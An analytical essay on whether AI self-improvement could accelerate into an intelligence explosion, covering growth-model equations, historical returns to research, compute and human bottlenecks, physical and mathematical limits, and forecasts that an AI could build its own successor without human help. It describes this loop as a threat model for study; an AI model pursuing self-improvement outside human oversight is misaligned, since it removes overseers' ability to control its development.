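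Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so things may have changed between the report and the interview. But both statements could be true even of the same months. Suppose a lab's index still rises by ten points a year, but would have risen by only six without AI because improvements are getting harder to find. AI would then account for 40 per cent of the progress, although the lab was moving no faster than before.

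## How fast self-improvement would go

AI systems can do a growing share of AI research without speeding up progress if improvements are also getting harder to find. How fast self-improvement would go depends on which effect is stronger. Human history is the longest record of both effects, but Chollet and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from it.

### Linear or exponential

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers improved enormously. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy had kept growing instead of levelling off. They used different measures of progress, and the history of computer chips shows how much the choice of measure matters.

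From the early 1970s, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If each doubling counts as one advance, progress was linear, which fits Chollet's description. If we count transistors, it was exponential, with about a three-million-fold increase over 43 years, which fits Yudkowsky's. Research effort also grew exponentially. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the doublings came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

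Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every area they studied. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, but the economy's productivity has not grown any faster. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to measure the importance of discoveries more directly by asking scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. Physicists tended to prefer those from the 1910s to the 1930s, while ratings in chemistry and medicine rose slightly over time. These findings roughly support Chollet, though it can take decades to see how important a discovery is.

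World output has grown by around 3 per cent a year over the past half-century. This growth is exponential, so Yudkowsky is right that civilisation has not advanced linearly by this measure. But an intelligence explosion requires a rising growth rate, and the rate has not risen in that time. The best evidence that human progress ever accelerated comes from a much longer period.

### Population over a million years

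*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses world population as a stand-in for technology because, for most of history, people lived close to subsistence, and a better way of producing food increased the population instead of making people richer. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Charles Jones, 1999) likewise describes thousands of years in which technology and population grew but living standards barely rose.

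Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use the results. Kremer concluded that the population growth rate should rise in proportion to population. His figures broadly fit this until recent decades.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
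|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | Less than 0.00073% | More than 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. But the regions differed in other ways too. For example, the Old World had many more animals that people could domesticate.

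The early figures are much less reliable than they look in the table. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, as far as he could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, and an error of that size is quite possible, then growth slowed, with the doubling time rising from about 1,670 years to 2,040.

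Estimates of world output don't provide an independent check. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rates of output and population rose roughly in line with their size. But its output data come from DeLong (1998), who relied on Kremer's population figures and on estimates of world income per person that begin only in 1820.

Garfinkel thinks that a single change around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long, steady acceleration. In a detailed reply to his essay, a commenter accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but points out that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with a series of separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers and so can fit almost anything. It is safe to say that growth was much faster in modern times than in prehistory,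 but much less certain that it rose in proportion to population.

### A model of research

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant,

change in A per year = A^φ × L^λ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology, A, affects further progress. If φ = 0, existing technology has no effect on how much people add each year. If φ = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly addition, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. Between these values, the additions get larger but the percentage growth rate falls, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by only about 52 per cent.

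Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Suppose L grows at a fixed percentage each year and φ is below 1. The top of the fraction rises with research effort, and the bottom rises with technology. If A grows slowly, the top rises faster and growth picks up. If A grows quickly, the bottom catches up and growth slows. The growth rate eventually settles where the two balance:

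growth rate of A = r × growth rate of L, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The returns to research are written as r. Chip density grew about 35 per cent a year on a logarithmic scale and research effort about 7 per cent, so r, the ratio of the two, was about 5. Each doubling of density required only about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. For the US economy as a whole, the figures in Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but much faster in the economy as a whole.

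The result changes if technology itself supplies the researchers. Suppose L rises in proportion to A, as it might if more efficient software let the same chips run more AI researchers. The equation becomes

change in A per year = A^(φ + λ)

Growth now accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same condition as r > 1, since r = λ / (1 − φ). The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1 − φ − λ), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the last. If φ + λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and if it is 0.8, each takes 15 per cent more. The first doubling in the table takes a year.

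| | φ + λ = 0.8 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Total for ten | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

In the last column, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and nobody expects a real process to follow the equation that far. The first column shows that self-improvement can slow down and still be fast by human standards, since ten doublings are a thousandfold increase.

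The sum φ + λ is easy to confuse with r. Both equal 1 under the same conditions, but otherwise they generally differ. If φ and λ are both 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and r is 1.5. If φ is 0.2 and λ is 0.6, the sum is 0.8 and r is 0.75.

### How people entered the loop and left it

Human history contains both kinds of growth because the connection between technology and research effort changed. Before modern times, better technology allowed more people to survive, and the larger population invented more technology. In Kremer's model, if land accounts for about a third of output, as he suggests, doubling productivity eventually supports eight times as many people. L then rises with the cube of A, and growth accelerates whenever φ + 3λ exceeds 1, which means r only has to exceed one third.

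The estimate of 0.3 for the modern US economy is close to that boundary. This may explain why Garfinkel finds that Kremer's model might not predict acceleration if one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data. Returns to research may have been different for ancient farmers.

The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the historical curve and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that date.

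Research effort could still grow after that, because more people went to university and a larger share of them became researchers. But new inventions no longer led to a matching increase in the number of inventors. In the model, a steady rise in L gives steady growth in A, which fits the past half-century fairly well. Sunehag points out that yearly progress can even speed up while each advance takes more work, as long as society keeps finding more people and resources for research.

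AI could restore the loop by turning computing power into researchers. A company that makes its AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips, without the 20-year wait for human researchers to grow up. However, this connection is weaker than the one in Kremer's model, where doubling productivity led to eight times as many people. With an r of 0.5, for instance, a farming civilisation would speed up, but an AI company that relied only on extra copies would slow down. So AI progress might not accelerate even if Kremer was right about human history.

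### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed for a given level of performance halves. Cunningham and colleagues, like Genewein and colleagues, assume that this efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, on the boundary.

Both numbers in that division are very uncertain. Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold in small models to 10-fold when they include every stage of training. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. Growth in effort is also hard to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than assumed,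 the same rate of progress implies a lower r.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns in AI software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled the consequences with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They thought a software explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

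Better AI adds to research effort through better work as well as through more copies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research productivity has to rise with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Past models suggest that tripling training efficiency adds about seven points. If each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, seven points triple research effort, so L grows as fast as A. With r equal to 1, a larger gain per point makes growth accelerate.

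Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point, by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported over the 16 points between its model of early 2025 and a recent one. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold. They conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They consider fourfold an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the figure for the latest few points could be much higher than the average.

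Even an accelerating loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI progress will first speed up on tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, while broader abilities lag behind. A part of the training software that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, so this kind of progress may end once the easy improvements are finished, unless AI has also begun to make the harder ones.

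### Computing power and human bottlenecks

So far the model has treated research effort as a single quantity, but in AI research it includes both thinking and experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out how the condition for acceleration changes if AI replaces human researchers but the number of chips stays fixed. The last column of the table applies their conditions to the example in which φ and λ are both 0.6. The middle row uses Kwa's guess of 0.45 for the weight of computing power.

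| Thinking and computing power | Condition for acceleration | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking easily replaces computing power | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so growth accelerates |
| Each can partly replace the other | φ + (1 − 0.45)λ > 1 | 0.93, so growth slows |
| Each is useless without enough of the other | φ > 1 | 0.6, so growth slows |

The condition in the last row, φ greater than 1, is very demanding because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers is already enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Of their two estimates from company data, one points to the first row and the other to the last. The dispute over computing power therefore matters more than a small change in r.

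It is also risky to assume that past efficiency gains would continue on fixed hardware. Many improvements have helped large models much more than small ones, so developers benefited from them only because they kept buying more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could keep inventing algorithms but get little use from them.

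People may also be a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds this idea to a growth model in which better technology has two separate effects. Greater efficiency produces more AI research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

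In the most extreme case, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and people still do 10 per cent of them. Extra AI copies would then achieve nothing, because the human tasks would limit the pace. If better AI cut the human share to 5 per cent, the same staff could support twice as much research, so research could keep accelerating if the human share shrank quickly enough. But this model of research leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would not ease just because AI could do more of the thinking.

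*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about bottlenecks in a model of the whole economy. In the model, progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This is a result about the equations under those assumptions, and full automation of software research is a large assumption. The simulation does show that several weak feedback loops can have a strong effect together.

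Loops that involve hardware have better returns but take longer, because new chips have to be manufactured before they can run anything. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip designs about 65 per cent and greater chip production about 80 per cent. The history of chips supports the higher figure for design, since each doubling made the next one 14 per cent harder but could supply twice as many AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that automating production would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, while automated research might not do so by itself.

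### The time between generations

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces it with separate steps, because a new model can contribute only after training. He calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, a singularity is impossible, since only a finite number of steps fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount.

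Growth can still be very fast. Suppose that A starts at 2, and each generation adds A² to it. A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, in four steps of equal length. An exponent of 2 is far above any estimate for AI research, but the example shows that ruling out infinite growth is not very reassuring. Ord thinks a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

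In the 1.2 column of the earlier table, the twentieth doubling would take less than a month. If training a model takes three months, progress can stay on that curve only if each new model is several doublings better than the last, or if developers can improve models without a long training run. Human generations took much longer. A child who survived because of better farming could not invent anything for at least a decade, which helps explain why growth took thousands of years to become noticeable even though it was accelerating.

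*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the self-improvement loop the way epidemiologists describe an infection, using a reproduction number. This is the amount of extra improvement that one improvement leads to in the next cycle, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of research. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers or chips a company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

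This makes the loop hard to recognise from outside. A company below the threshold can advance quickly by spending more, and one that crosses it can at first look no different. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice its earlier rate therefore doesn't show that the company is above the threshold. Burtsev also shows that companies can be below the threshold individually but above it together. Suppose each improvement at one of three companies leads, on average, to 0.7 new improvements at that company and 0.2 at each of the other two. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

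In Burtsev's simulations, the speed of self-improvement depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. Moving from an imagined level of AI that is roughly human to one far beyond it takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with strong feedback. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate possibilities, not to predict dates.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He thinks they need strong evidence, because accelerating growth is unusual and would have to last until machines were far more intelligent than people. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that heads for a singularity, is a strong assumption.

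Ord answers that growth needs to follow such a curve only for a while. At φ + λ = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, and if the equation failed after that, it would make little difference to the people affected. Defenders can also cite human history as a precedent for acceleration, but Garfinkel's criticisms make that precedent weaker than it once looked. Thorstad is right that defenders have not met the burden of proof, at least for a process that continues over many doublings.

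Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and he cites the research on Moore's law as evidence. The growth model already includes this effect, and chips are a poor example for his argument because the number of researchers needed to grow only 18-fold while transistor density rose by a factor of millions. His objection is much stronger for the wider economy, where r is about 0.3. For AI software, an r of 1 leaves the question open.

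He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields. If intelligence works the same way, a huge increase in the number or speed of chips might make machines only modestly cleverer. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI progress would be slow if each new ability took exponentially more effective computing power.

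This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress, which is partly a matter of choice. Each equal gain in chess rating multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so steady progress is linear in rating but exponential in that ratio. The self-improvement loop depends on how much more research a better model gets done. Cunningham and colleagues address this directly with their 15 per cent threshold. Their estimate of 9 per cent falls below it, which gives Thorstad some support for the period up to early 2026.

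Thorstad adds that bottlenecks could hold up the whole process even if most of it became very fast. Whitfill and Wu give precise conditions for this, and their estimates conflict, so he could be right. Defenders reply that researchers can find substitutes for whatever is scarce, but have not shown that AI researchers could do so indefinitely with a fixed number of chips.

### Forecasts

In August 2025 METR published a study in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the probability that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Neither group had seen the evidence from 2026, including the faster progress at Anthropic.

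In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible, because a system might build its successor and still not speed up progress threefold if experiments take as long as before or the successor is only slightly better. Political opposition could also slow progress. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

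### What history can supply

Human records give usable estimates of r wherever technology and research effort both grew steadily for a long time. The estimates range from about 0.3 to 5, so there is no single human value to apply to machines. They still make it reasonable to expect ideas in AI to keep getting harder to find, and they show that this alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

The records are less useful for separating φ from λ, and how quickly each doubling shortens depends on both. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last when φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.3, but 81 per cent as long when φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.9. Kremer's long series can't settle this either. He shows that if φ were 0 instead of 1, population growth would rise with population to the power of two thirds instead of in direct proportion. The early data are too poor to tell these curves apart with much confidence.

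An estimate of λ from human research might also mislead. The number of human researchers has usually grown by a few per cent a year, and the new researchers have brought different training and interests. An AI company could add a million copies of one model in a week, and their shared blind spots might lead to far more duplicated work, unless faster communication made up for it.

Human history has no record of several other parameters. Nobody could turn a discovery into better researchers within months, so the past contains no measurement of how much a more capable model adds to research. It also doesn't show how far thinking can replace experiments once thinking becomes a thousand times cheaper. AI companies could start to find out with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing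 power, or twice as much of both.

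## Whether improvement can go on without end

A self-improvement loop could speed up for years and still reach a limit. People who write that machines could improve "indefinitely" may mean only that nobody knows of a point where improvement would have to stop. Some make the much stronger claim that no such point exists. Others accept a limit but think it is far above human ability.

Human history supports only the claim that no limit to improvement is known. Knowledge would have grown in much the same way so far even if it were going to reach a limit in a century, so past achievements can't show how much more improvement is possible.

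A system can keep improving forever without ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its answers wrong, and each successor makes half as many mistakes as the model before it. Every successor is more accurate than the last, but accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the tenth successor is already within 0.06 percentage points of that limit.

### Physical limits

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that physics sets for any intelligent system. One is the energy needed to erase information. Landauer's principle gives the minimum for each bit:

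minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 1,000-watt AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 10⁻¹² joules on each. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 350,000 times the minimum. That leaves a lot of room, but if energy efficiency improved by half every year, chips would use it up in about 31 years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

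Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. If a one-gigawatt data centre doubled its power use every year, after 27 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large system can work together. Light travels about 15 centimetres during one cycle of a chip that runs two billion cycles a second. A message between data centres on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, or more than 130 million cycles. A bigger system can do more in total, but its parts have to work for longer without receiving information from one another.

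These limits don't show how intelligent a machine could become, because nobody knows how much the best possible design could do with a given amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits don't easily settle, for instance, whether a superhuman AI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### The limit on matrix multiplication

Mathematics can set limits that better hardware doesn't remove. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). For two n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within blocks reduces the total for large matrices to about n^2.81.

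The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because every method has to produce n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. But between 1990 and 2024 the lowest proven upper bound fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described one new bound as the end of the line for the technique that researchers had relied on for decades.

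In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave a proof that constructs the faster algorithm explicitly. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument could not get below 2.25, but left open whether a different argument could.

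A month later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. With a faster method, one could keep compressing certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate result allows.

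The table shows what each exponent means for matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Status | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schoolbook method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Record in 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | AI result, 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | Ruled out by OpenAI's November 2026 proof | 100 million |

OpenAI's October proof therefore brought roughly a threefold gain, which other researchers have since proved in their own ways. Its November proof, which OpenAI also released in a formal Lean version, rules out the further tenfold gain many researchers had hoped for. Constant factors matter a great deal at this size, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. People had already covered 84 per cent of the distance from 3 to 2.25, so in this case the limit was not far above human ability.

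The three-decade plateau near 2.37 reflected the limit of the methods people were using, though it could easily have been mistaken for the true limit. A plateau in AI progress would be just as ambiguous. Even the true limit applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so developers can still design networks that need fewer multiplications or tolerate approximate answers.

### Limits set by the task

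Some tasks leave no room for improvement because a machine already does them perfectly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and produced a program that cannot lose. A later program might set better traps for weak players, but it could never beat this one.

Performance on other tasks is limited by how predictable the world is. No system can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow the further ahead the forecast goes. If the errors double every two days, making the measurements ten times as accurate extends a useful forecast by less than a week.

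A system that has mastered one task can move on to another, so a ceiling on each task doesn't by itself limit intelligence in general. Genewein and colleagues use a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that covers every task a computer could in principle simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the system can expect on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks have a smaller K, so they count for more in the total. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible total. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some programs get closer to it as they receive more computation.

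By this measure, machines could improve forever without passing a fixed ceiling. For the simplest of these programs, the computing power needed for each equal gain would grow very rapidly, so progress could be extremely slow.

### Gödel machines and incompleteness

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 can look like a barrier to self-improving machines. It shows that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. This matters for the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would help.

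Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the program axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its surroundings and its goal. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for new code and a proof that

expected benefit of switching now > expected benefit of keeping the present code

If the machine keeps its present code, it can go on searching for a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would save three hours of work, but another hour of searching would find an incompatible one that saves five. Searching would then save a net four hours, so the machine can't prove that making the three-hour rewrite now is better, and it keeps searching. Every change it makes is the best one available, as far as it can prove from its axioms.

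Because of incompleteness, even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people couldn't do much with such improvements either. But people often adopt changes without proof, as naval surgeons could do with oranges and lemons after Lind's trial. A Gödel machine could learn from a trial too, but only if its axioms covered how to weigh the evidence.

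Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't limit how far a machine can improve. A machine may be able to prove that endlessly many changes are useful, and one that relies on tests doesn't need proofs. In mathematics, incompleteness even guarantees that there is always more to do, because adding an unprovable truth as a new axiom gives a stronger system with unprovable truths of its own.

Computer science has other examples of improvement that never ends. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems, admittedly artificial ones, have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Similarly, no compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code for a computer to run, can always produce the shortest possible result. There is therefore always a better compiler, but endless improvement of this kind can amount to very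 little, because each new compiler might only add a special rule for a single case that the last one missed.

### A proposed threshold of self-reference

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that a system needs a complete description of itself for lasting self-improvement. They build on John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His self-reproducing machine contains its own blueprint. It copies the blueprint, follows one copy to build a new machine, and gives that machine another copy.

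Zhang and colleagues describe the counterpart as a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified successor. A standard theorem of computer science guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in a formal model, only systems with this structure can keep modifying themselves recursively. They find no evidence that today's language models have this structure, partly because the models aren't known to have access to their own weights.

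Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with this structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. But in the proof, the program works through every possible text in order and accepts every change, so it reaches useless programs as well as good ones. Finding a particular 100-bit piece of code this way would take more than 10³⁰ steps. They acknowledge that their theorems don't guarantee better performance.

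They also prove that the structure is necessary, but only for a self-contained system that can rewrite every part of itself. Agents at an AI company don't have to be self-contained, because the company can give them the files that hold a model's code and weights. The agents can also improve something without being able to change everything. A system that receives its own code from outside doesn't meet Zhang and colleagues' definition of autonomy, but that needn't slow it down. People improved their science for centuries without a blueprint of the brain, although they weren't trying to redesign the brain.

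As evidence for a threshold, the paper points out that current self-improvement loops tend to level off after a few rounds. Unreliable checking could explain this pattern equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving two groups of agents the same reliable checks, letting only one group inspect its own code and weights, and seeing which group improves for longer.

Zhang and colleagues discuss two further obstacles from logic. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it would reach a given level of performance. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove its own reasoning sound, so a machine can't fully certify a successor that reasons as it does. Neither result prevents a machine from running a particular successor for a limited time and judging the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these obstacles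 limit self-improvement but don't rule it out.

### Slow growth and distant limits

Improvement might have no ceiling and still be slow. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument in a 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Chess programs gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Leaving out a constant,

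change in I per year = log I

Intelligence after T years would then be roughly proportional to T × log T. Between year 100 and year 1,000, it would increase about 15-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" but says we can't know for sure.

His formula also assumes that a designer's skill determines how many units of intelligence it adds each year. Skill might instead determine the percentage it adds:

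change in I per year = I × log I

In that case, the logarithm of I grows exponentially, and I itself grows even faster. Felten's example seems to fit percentages better, since the people who wrote chess programs improved their algorithms exponentially. But they may have needed more and more effort to do so, and a machine doing the same work might too, so we can't tell from the chess record alone whether self-improvement would be slow.

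In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that no mind can expand faster than light and that growth would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. But he says it is a fallacy, which he calls "bounded, therefore harmless", to conclude that there is nothing to worry about, since a supernova is dangerous without being infinitely hot. He adds that the cleverest chimpanzees would have been a poor guide to what humans could do. Genewein and colleagues also think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems.

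Yudkowsky is right that a limit on improvement can be very high, but his reply doesn't show how high it is in any particular field. Human Go players turned out to be far below what was possible, whereas mathematicians working on matrix multiplication had already made most of the possible improvement.

### Growth curves that reach infinity

When φ + λ is above 1, the growth model predicts infinite technology on a definite date. Physical resources are finite, so the equation has to fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape, typically long before that date. World population growth slowed in this way after the 1960s. They write that nobody knows when the frictions will begin to matter for AI research.

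One simple way to add a ceiling, K, to the earlier example is

change in A per year = A^1.2 × (1 − A/K)

If A starts at 1 and the ceiling is a million, ten doublings bring A to about 1,000. The ceiling then reduces growth by only 0.1 per cent, which is too little to detect. The percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches a sixth of the ceiling, when fewer than three doublings remain. If a company's progress followed this equation and its percentage growth rate was still rising, the company could conclude only that the ceiling was more than six times its present level.
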